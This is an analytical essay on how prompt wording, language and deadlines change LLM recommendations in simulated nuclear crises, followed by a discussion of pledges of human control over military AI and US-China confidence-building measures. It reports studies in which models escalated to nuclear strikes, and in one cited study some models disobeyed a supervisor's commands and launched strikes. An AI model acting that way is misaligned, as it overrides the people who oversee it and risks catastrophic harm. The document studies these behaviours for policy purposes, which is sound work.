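A planner can paste doctrine into the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. A developer can also train the model on doctrine. *SALUTE* (2026), for example, adapts models to defence work with questions built from military texts, including some about how a doctrinal judgment depends on conditions, limits and exceptions. New wording in a prompt takes effect immediately, but a model trained on an old edition may keep giving the old advice until someone retrains it.

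Models don't always follow doctrine they have learned. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation, and found "critical gaps" in how safely they handled them. *WARBENCH* (2026) covers 136 military scenarios. In the 71 where one side was far stronger than the other, models frequently abandoned doctrine. They also became more likely to ignore legal limits when trying to solve unwinnable problems. This is worrying because a side that is losing badly has the strongest reason to escalate.

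### The experiments of 2024

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models control eight invented countries during 14 days of simulated crisis. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base had not gone through the usual training to give answers that people rate highly. Each day, the models chose every country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack.

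All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with national security experts in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly with the details of the scenario.

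These models are now obsolete. The studies remain useful mainly for their methods, which later researchers borrowed, and for raising the question of whether users could control the escalation by writing better instructions.

### One changed instruction

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this with a simplified version of Rivera's game. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to escalate readily.

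Each day a program sent the model about 1,800 words describing the world from one country's point of view, and the model replied with that country's actions. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. With the standard prompt, the average score was 6.37 per country.

Elbaum and Panter then added an instruction of fewer than 50 words that required the model to write private notes on "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk" before committing to any action. The countries, their goals and the list of actions stayed the same. The average score fell 57%, to 2.76. There were no nuclear actions, compared with 0.08 per country per game under the standard prompt, or about six over the ten games. The countries still became more aggressive over the fortnight, but they finished with a score of 6.5 rather than 11.1.

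Two other instructions had smaller effects. Asking for notes on how to balance the country's goals against the risk of a bad reaction lowered the average to 4.61. Adding five general principles from a RAND review of research on escalation lowered the average by only about 8%. One was that adversaries may find offensive capabilities threatening.

The five principles are the closest of these texts to doctrine, because they give general advice and leave the model to apply it. If other models behave the same way, a paragraph urging caution will do less to prevent escalation than a procedure that makes the software work out a peaceful option before it proposes a strike. Most of the cautions in the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine are general advice and don't require such a procedure.

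The result is less impressive than it looks, because the model was more or less told what to conclude. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. And they got a 48% reduction without changing the wording, by lowering the setting that controls how random the model's answers are.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but ten games per prompt with one small model is weak evidence for that. If a 50-word instruction can make a model this much less aggressive, a carelessly written one might make it more aggressive.

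### Survival, coercion and the name of the country

Many nuclear doctrines mention threats to a state's survival. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested how such language affects a model's advice. The researchers came from CSIS and Scale AI, which also builds military planning software.

Experts in international relations wrote 76 scenarios about escalation. In each, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and recommended one of five options:

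- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order. Some versions of the prompts added that the situation endangered the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. With these additions, the share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no clear change. When the added text mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's advice clearly changed. The statements about survival and nuclear strikes always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

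Changing the name of the country had a larger effect. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear option in an average of 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

The models seem to draw on what they have learned about each country's policies. In a small follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders mostly ignored an adversary's doctrine when they judged its intentions. If future leaders rely on AI advisers, published doctrine could influence them more, because the software may mention it unprompted. But a model can mention a policy without it having much effect on the recommendation. The models recommended nuclear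 use for China only slightly less often than for Britain, which has made no such promise.

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, found that framing had a larger effect in a simulated dispute over Greenland. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. The researchers counted four kinds of action as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance. These made up 10.7% of choices with the ordinary prompt and 28.6% when the prompt emphasised possible American coercion. Every model became more aggressive. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the least and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, the most.

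A separate prompt about international law and Greenland's right to self-determination produced a rate of 10.9%, almost the same as under the ordinary prompt. Adl and Williams take this as evidence that legal language can offset coercive language. But the two texts appeared in different games, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would respond to both together, such as when a planner gives it an aggressive strategy and a legal manual.

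The exact figures are also unreliable. Adl and Williams classify 317 of the 2,572 games in English as probable mock runs, in which a stand-in program supplied the answers. All eight models moved the same way, so the direction of the effect is believable, but its size needs another test.

### The language of the prompt

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) changed the language of the prompt while trying to keep its meaning the same. In his game, two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called oranium. After nine rounds, the model advises Alpha on the tenth and last. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees victory by destroying Beta, which can't retaliate. The prompt states that Alpha's leaders expect to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

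Touchent ran each version 30 times. The table shows the share of runs in which the model launched, with the English results first and the Japanese results second.

| Model | Alpha losing | Sides level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
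| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

Like GPT-5.2, four more models launched in most runs in both languages. Japanese therefore made some models more restrained, but only ones that already hesitated in English.

To find out why, Touchent reran the version in which Alpha was winning with Claude Sonnet, telling the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when it had to reason in English and 37% when it had to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80%. The language of the reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the language of the prompt.

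Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the bombings of 1945, leads models to focus more on victims. Claude Sonnet did mention moral costs more often in Japanese, although the prompt did not mention them. When it reasoned in English, it launched in 8% of the runs with moral language and 65% of those without it. But the model produces its reasoning and its decision together, so the moral language may not have caused the restraint.

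A less noticeable change may matter more to people who write instructions for software. In English runs when Alpha was winning, Claude Sonnet launched 40% of the time with no instruction on how to reason, and 93% of the time when told to think and write all its analysis in English. An official checking a prompt for aggressive wording would have no reason to object to that instruction.

The findings also matter for alliances that work in more than one language, such as NATO, whose official languages are English and French. When Alpha was winning, switching from English to French reduced Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to zero but raised Gemini Pro's from 53% to 100%. Two allies could give the same plan to the same software in different languages and get different advice, and neither could assume that its own language was safer.

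Claude Opus translated the prompts, so small differences in meaning may have affected the main results. Translation differences can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because both figures come from the same English prompt.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's next move and announced what it would do. It then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which could differ from its announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score but hid the scores from the models. A limited nuclear strike scored 450 and all-out war scored 1,000.

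GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often when a scenario had a deadline. In open-ended games, its median peak escalation level was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it won none of its games against the other two models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, its median peak was 900, and it won six out of eight.

In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns while Gemini came to dismiss its threats. On turn 19 of 20, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes and described them as "strictly limited to military targets". A rule that simulated accidents then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war.

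The deadlines came with other changes to the text, so Payne could not fully separate their effects. In one scenario, the prompt said success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, about regime survival, it said "all options must be considered". A model that used nuclear weapons after reading those lines may have been following instructions rather than reacting to the deadline.

A scenario about mining rights that expired after 15 turns is a better test, because its text did not invite nuclear use. GPT-5.2 peaked between 450 and 725 in this scenario, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended games. But the prompt also said that the winner would take everything, and GPT-5.2 played the scenario only twice. The deadline probably made it more aggressive, though the size of the effect is unknown.

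A doctrine that stresses speed could produce a similar prompt. If a staff officer tells the model that the force must act before the enemy's next strike, the prompt sets a deadline, whether or not waiting would be disastrous.

Payne's prompts also included a line of doctrine for each side. One country had a policy of "flexible response", which means matching the reply to the attack, and the other threatened "massive retaliation". The two countries also had different leaders, armies and arsenals, and Payne never changed the doctrine alone, so the results can't show the effect of doctrine by itself. Each model kept its own style of play whichever country it led, which suggests that the countries' profiles mattered less than the choice of model.

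### What stays the same when the wording changes

Some findings concern a model's general tendencies rather than its instructions. In Payne's games, no model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Models also respond differently to the same text. Across Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, a gap almost twice the largest effect of their added sentences. A ministry that spent months revising its prompts could easily undo that work by switching models.

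The same model can also give conflicting answers to the same question. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Two officers could therefore ask the same question and get opposite advice, so a planner should ask several times before treating one answer as typical of the model. Consistency doesn't make the advice safe, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of answers.

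Written limits may also fail. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that placed 12 models, including GPT-4o and o1, in simulations with a supervisor. Some models disobeyed the supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning ability did not solve the problem. An instruction not to use a weapon is therefore a poor substitute for keeping the software disconnected from it.

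### Games, new versions and human planners

Sceptics can reasonably object that the models treat these scenarios as games, in which the sensible move is the one that wins. Touchent presented his scenario as a game partly because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. In Payne's simulation, the side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory, so escalating was often simply a good strategy.

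GPT-5.2's results support this objection. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs in every language and reached the level of a nuclear strike or beyond in 64% of Payne's games. When Jensen and colleagues asked it to recommend a policy, with no points to win, it chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers. The many extra chances to use a weapon in a long game are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The high rates of nuclear use in the games therefore poorly predict what a model would tell a real general.

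The objection is weaker against the findings on wording, because those compare two prompts within the same game. If Claude Sonnet treated Touchent's scenario as a game in English, it presumably did so in Japanese too. Real planners may also present the problem as a game. Thunderforge is meant to wargame courses of action, and a staff that asks it which one would win is close to repeating Touchent's experiment.

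Results also change between versions, and companies have already released newer models than the ones in these studies. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of a nuclear strike or beyond in 86% of its games in Payne's study. Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues, and Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of Touchent's English runs when the sides were level. Each study used a different test, so these figures don't show whether Claude became safer or more dangerous. A ministry would have to repeat its tests whenever its supplier updated the model. The more general finding that small changes to the text can change the advice has held from 2024 to 2026.

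Human review reduces the danger from an AI adviser's proposals, but a change in the wording of its instructions can still raise the remaining danger by the same proportion as it would without review. An officer can reject a proposal for a nuclear threat, and most would. Suppose a model proposes such threats in 20% of crises and its users reject nine out of ten. The threats then go ahead in 2% of crises. If a change of wording raises the model's rate to 28% and users still reject nine out of ten, the threats go ahead in 2.8% of crises. Both rates have risen by 40%.

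Human reviewers are also better at rejecting bad proposals than at noticing missing ones. A tired officer with three options on a screen may reject the most violent one without noticing that the software never offered a pause or a phone call. Automation bias makes this oversight more likely. None of these studies measured how much the models' advice changes officers' decisions, and Jensen and colleagues leave that question to future research.

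### From software to governments

The experiments on prompts are good evidence that the wording of instructions can change what an AI adviser recommends, but they don't show that the same wording would change what a government does. Unlike a model, a president has voters, allies and memories of earlier crises, can ask the people who wrote a doctrine what they meant, and has something to lose if the country is destroyed. Human leaders have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while at least one side reached the level of a nuclear strike in 95% of Payne's games.

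The studies also provide little evidence about how rivals would react to a published doctrine. Payne's models received information about what the other side announced and did, but he didn't test whether changing one side's written doctrine made the other more cautious or more aggressive.

None of these escalation experiments compared two versions of a real military document. A researcher could give a model the same crisis twice, once with an instruction that "a human initiates actions" and once with the targeting doctrine's phrase about AI initiating them "with human monitoring", then repeat the test with several models, in more than one language, and with and without a deadline. The test would be cheap, and planners could use the results before putting the new doctrine into their software. Researchers would still have to study people to learn how a foreign general staff would interpret the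 same change.

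## Whether pledges of human control make escalation less likely

Governments address pledges of human control directly to rivals, who otherwise have to learn what they can from doctrine written mainly for a government's own officers. Since 2022 the United States, Britain, France and China have all said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had reached a broader agreement on military AI. No crisis has yet tested any of these statements, so the case for them rests on how they might work and on what older agreements achieved.

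### What a pledge could change

A pledge of human control might reassure a rival. A captain who believes the other side's unmanned boats can't fire without a person's approval has less reason to fire first. This effect depends only on the captain's belief, so a false pledge would work just as well until somebody found out.

A pledge might also slow decisions down, but only if the government keeps it. A navy that wants a person to approve each shot has to build radio links and staff consoles, and that person then has a chance to consider what the shot would do. Keeping the pledge would help even if the rival didn't believe it.

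Third, pledges of human control might make escalation less likely after a machine attacks. If both governments have said that machines should not start fights, the victim's leaders have a reason to ask whether the software failed, and the other government can admit a malfunction without admitting to an act of war.

But a pledge can make an attack look more deliberate. If a government has promised that a person approves every shot, a shot suggests that somebody approved it. Suppose a navy's unmanned boats wrongly open fire ten times in a decade, eight times because of a malfunction and twice on secret orders. A victim who knew these figures would put the chance of an accident at 80%. The navy then pledges human control and keeps the pledge well enough to cut malfunctions to two a decade, while secret orders continue at the same rate. The chance that any given attack was an accident falls to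 50%.

If the victim retaliates in 20% of cases before the pledge and 50% afterwards, matching its suspicion that the attack was deliberate, its mistaken retaliations for malfunctions fall from 1.6 to 1 per decade. The pledge still helps, but it reduces mistaken retaliation by less than half even though it prevents three-quarters of the malfunctions.

Pledges of human control can also weaken deterrence, because a rival who expects a slow human response may push further than one who fears an automatic one.

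### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that a state can make or break without penalty. Sterbenz explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that the target of such a threat can't tell whether it is real, because even states that would never carry it out would gain if it worked. Promises of restraint have the same weakness, because a government planning a surprise attack with autonomous weapons has the most to gain from promising never to launch one.

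A costly signal solves this if a lying government would lose too much by sending it but an honest one could bear the loss. Suppose the government planning the surprise attack would gain 10 from being believed. It would give a speech, because it would lose nothing by doing so. It would refuse to invite foreign observers to its weapons tests, because they would discover the plan and it would lose 12. A government planning no attack might lose only 3, by revealing minor secrets, and could reasonably invite them.

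CSET's *Decoding Intentions* describes four ways to make a signal about AI costly:

- **Tying hands** means committing in public, so that leaders pay politically if they go back on it. This is weaker than throwing away the steering wheel, because a leader can still break the promise.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, for example by building expensive facilities to test AI systems.
- **Instalment costs** fall due later and keep falling due, as with inspections that continue for years.
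- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start, but the government may earn some of them back. Models whose reasoning people can interpret are one example, since they cost more to develop but may also prove more useful.

The last two categories come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), which tested all four in experiments. Each could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. Quek was not studying AI, but if the result carries over, the best first step for two governments that distrust each other would be a modest measure that also improves their own weapons, such as keeping better records of who approved what.

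Pledges of human control are harder to verify when that control depends on software. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could measure a missile and watch workers destroy it, but a weapon's software can be changed the day after an inspector checks it. Horowitz also notes that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is.

A more convincing pledge would therefore involve hardware. A navy could build a gun that fires only when a signal from a person reaches a separate circuit that no software update can bypass. The gun would be useless whenever an enemy jammed the signal, which is when navies most want autonomy. This would be a serious handicap even for a government that intended to keep its pledge, which is probably why the major powers have only issued statements.

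### The nuclear pledges

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. They made the promise in a paper submitted to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The word "informing" extends it to the people who judge whether an attack is under way.

China made a narrower pledge when President Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, both men affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that China's official summary made the same point, and that it was unclear whether talks or action would follow. This was China's first such statement, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI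 and nuclear* (2024).

The Lima wording covers the decision but not the warning that leads to it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. A state could give Petrov's job to software and still comply with the Lima statement, as long as a person gave the final order. That person might have five minutes to respond to a false report of many incoming missiles. Writing from Peking University, Qi (2026) similarly argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that the difficulty lies less in who controls the launch decision than in the spread of AI through many parts of the surrounding system.

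Congress gave the American commitment a firmer basis a month after Lima. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The section is a statement of policy, with no inspections or penalties. But a president can't repeal a law with a memorandum, which makes section 1638 the nearest thing in the record to tying hands. It was unaffected when Trump cancelled the guidance attached to Biden's AI memorandum in June 2026.

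The larger doubt is whether these pledges changed any state's plans. Horowitz argues that a state is less tempted to automate its nuclear forces if it is confident they would survive a first strike, and that less secure states may refuse to sign a pledge for the same reason they want automation. Consistent with this, Horowitz's list of states that have made the commitment does not include Russia, which has Perimetr, or North Korea. The United States, Britain and France would probably have kept humans in control without a pledge.

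China's pledge may be slightly more informative than America's. China's nuclear force has long been smaller and more vulnerable, and Horowitz suggests that autocrats could come to like automation because they distrust their own officers. A Chinese leader therefore had more to give up by pledging human control. China had also resisted talks on nuclear arms, so agreeing to even one sentence was a small concession.

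### The Shenzhen understanding

The understanding of November 2026 also concerns conventional forces, where autonomous weapons are likely to appear. It grew out of a summit in Washington that September, at which the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

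Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the result on CNBC, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his main statements. Bessent first said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.) In the same sentence he added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

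In the Chinese account, by contrast, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This account comes from Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua. Xi's proposal is about AI in general and mentions neither military decisions nor an agreement about them.

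VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains Bessent's version. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and the White House had not answered a request for more detail when Frudd (2026) reported the announcement in *Bessent*. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

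The table applies the three wordings to two invented cases.

| Wording | An officer launches a large swarm, which then picks its own targets | One unmanned boat fires on a patrol boat while nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent: humans involved in "any military decisions" | Broken, unless launching the swarm counts as involvement in each attack | Broken |
| Bessent: no "major military operation" launched without a human | Kept | Kept, unless one attack is a major operation |
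| Xi: AI always under human control | Kept if people can still stop the swarm | Broken if nobody could have stopped the boat |

Bessent's last version of the pledge is the easiest to keep. Armed forces rarely want a computer to start a campaign, and Directive 3000.09 already requires a person to decide to use an autonomous weapon, so both countries could probably comply without changing any boats or drones. But this version doesn't cover small clashes at sea, which are the most likely way for a machine to start a conflict that leaders then have to end.

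Bessent's first version would require much more. American warships carry guns that can shoot down missiles automatically, and under a strict reading of his sentence, their crews would have to approve each shot. Nobody in Washington has suggested changing how these guns operate, so either the administration doesn't read the sentence strictly or Bessent was speaking loosely.

Xi may have agreed to more than the Chinese account contains, or Bessent may have described a general remark as an agreement. After Lima, both governments published the point about nuclear weapons. A statement from the Chinese defence ministry repeating the military version in its own words would be better evidence than anything available now.

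A Chinese planner also has to weigh the interview against American texts that suggest otherwise, especially the targeting doctrine's forecast that AI will initiate actions while humans monitor. Since governments tend to trust what a rival writes for its own officers, the planner will probably trust the doctrine more than the interview. An American planner has the same problem with Xi's calls for intelligentized forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries.

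A pledge that humans will be "involved" gives a rival very little reassurance, because it is compatible with almost any doctrine. A person who monitors a machine is "involved" in some sense, so even a doctrine that requires only monitoring need not conflict with the pledge.

Congress could make the American side of the pledge harder to abandon. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills intended to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, Frudd notes. Neither has passed. Such a law would be hard to reverse, and Chinese officials could read it for themselves.

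### Two glossaries

Even a sincere written agreement would need words that mean the same thing in English and Chinese. American experts at Brookings and Chinese experts at Tsinghua University have been working on this by writing separate glossaries for an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019. Progress is slow. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

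"Meaningful human control" is the phrase that campaigners and diplomats use most. In the Brookings glossary, it has three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful; and engineers have tested the weapon and trained its operators properly.

In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese team notes that the phrase is not an official military term. The team takes it to mean that humans confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as target verification, aiming, and the moment before the strike.

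The Chinese experts' definition of meaningful human control is stricter than the American one. For example, a drone might circle for six hours and attack any enemy radar that switches on. An officer who knows the area and the drone well could have meaningful human control under the American definition just by deciding to launch it, but would not under the Chinese one, because nobody confirms the strike.

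The same glossary defines "human control", the phrase Chinese leaders actually use, more loosely. It treats the phrase as another name for controllability, which means that people can direct, supervise, suspend or stop a system. The circling drone meets that definition if it has a working recall signal. So when Xi calls for AI to remain "under human control", an American may wrongly take him to be promising that a person will approve each strike.

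The American experts define "loss of control" as a situation in which humans can't direct or oversee an AI system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese literature has no established definition. It proposes defining the term as a situation in which either people can't effectively oversee the system or intervene, or the system fails to operate as they intended.

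Suppose American targeting software mistakes a fishing boat for a warship while a supervisor who could have stopped it is looking elsewhere. This is a loss of control under the second part of the Chinese definition, but arguably not under the American definition. If the two governments had promised to report every loss of control, Chinese officials might expect a phone call that American officials saw no reason to make, and conclude that the Americans were hiding the incident.

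In the Chinese entry, the military lawyer Li Qiang also suggests borrowing two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it supports the group and also organises or plans its operations, and "effective control" of a particular act if it ordered that act. For a drone swarm, planning the mission would count as overall control and ordering each strike as effective control. Negotiators could then choose between two levels of control that are already supported by case law.

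The US and China have not agreed even on a name for the technology. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said in September that it "respects the US side's wording" on "super intelligence", but it did not adopt the term. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. A pledge about superintelligence in that sense would not cover any drone now in service.

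These glossaries are unofficial, and neither government has to follow them. Their main use is to show negotiators which sentences need an example attached.

### The UN decision

Definitions are even harder to agree on when more than a hundred governments are involved. In a lecture in Beijing on 30 June 2026, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's institute for disarmament research, said that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current climate. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that he still saw broad agreement that humans must keep control over the use of force.

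On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write the text. The governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision can't affect any government's threshold for escalation yet. Its most useful result might be a shared definition, though a text that every government can accept will probably be about as flexible as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

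### An agreement on incidents

Horowitz has proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would avoid some of these difficulties, because it deals with what governments do around an accident and doesn't require them to agree on how much autonomy is acceptable.

By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were regularly harassing each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement barred captains from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and required them to signal their intentions and keep clear of formations. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints, with little publicity.

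Dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships became less common after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In October 1973, when both fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war, their captains mostly kept to the rules. But the agreement could not settle real disputes. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there. Horowitz concludes that the agreement mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

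It worked partly because a captain could see whether the other ship was aiming a gun. Nobody can see whether an algorithm is doing the aiming, so a new agreement would do best to regulate visible behaviour again, such as how close an unmanned boat may come, what lights it shows and where it points its weapons. Those rules would apply whether a person or a program was steering. CNAS's *Confidence-Building Measures for Uncrewed Systems in the Indo-Pacific* (2024) likewise cites encouraging precedents from earlier periods, when adversaries agreed on rules for managing encounters between their forces.

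Horowitz puts more weight on sharing information about AI-enabled systems before anything goes wrong. He admits that this would work best in peacetime, and that the United States may hesitate to tell China anything that would make Chinese weapons more reliable. Withholding that information is also risky, because unreliable Chinese weapons endanger American sailors.

The incident channel agreed in September could become part of such an arrangement. Bessent described it on 10 November as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Qi offers the most practical account of what a military version should do. Officers would establish whether an anomaly was real, spreading or faked, rather than argue about blame. They would use a short standard form covering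 the time, the suspected cause and the steps taken to contain it.

The two countries' history with such channels is discouraging. They signed an agreement on maritime consultations in 1998. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to withhold communication when relations are bad, which is when an AI incident would be most dangerous.

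If someone does answer, "it was an accident" is also easy to say, and an attacker would claim the same. A government could make the claim more believable by giving something up, for instance by recalling every boat of the same type until engineers had found the fault. An attacker who needed those boats for the next strike would not do that.
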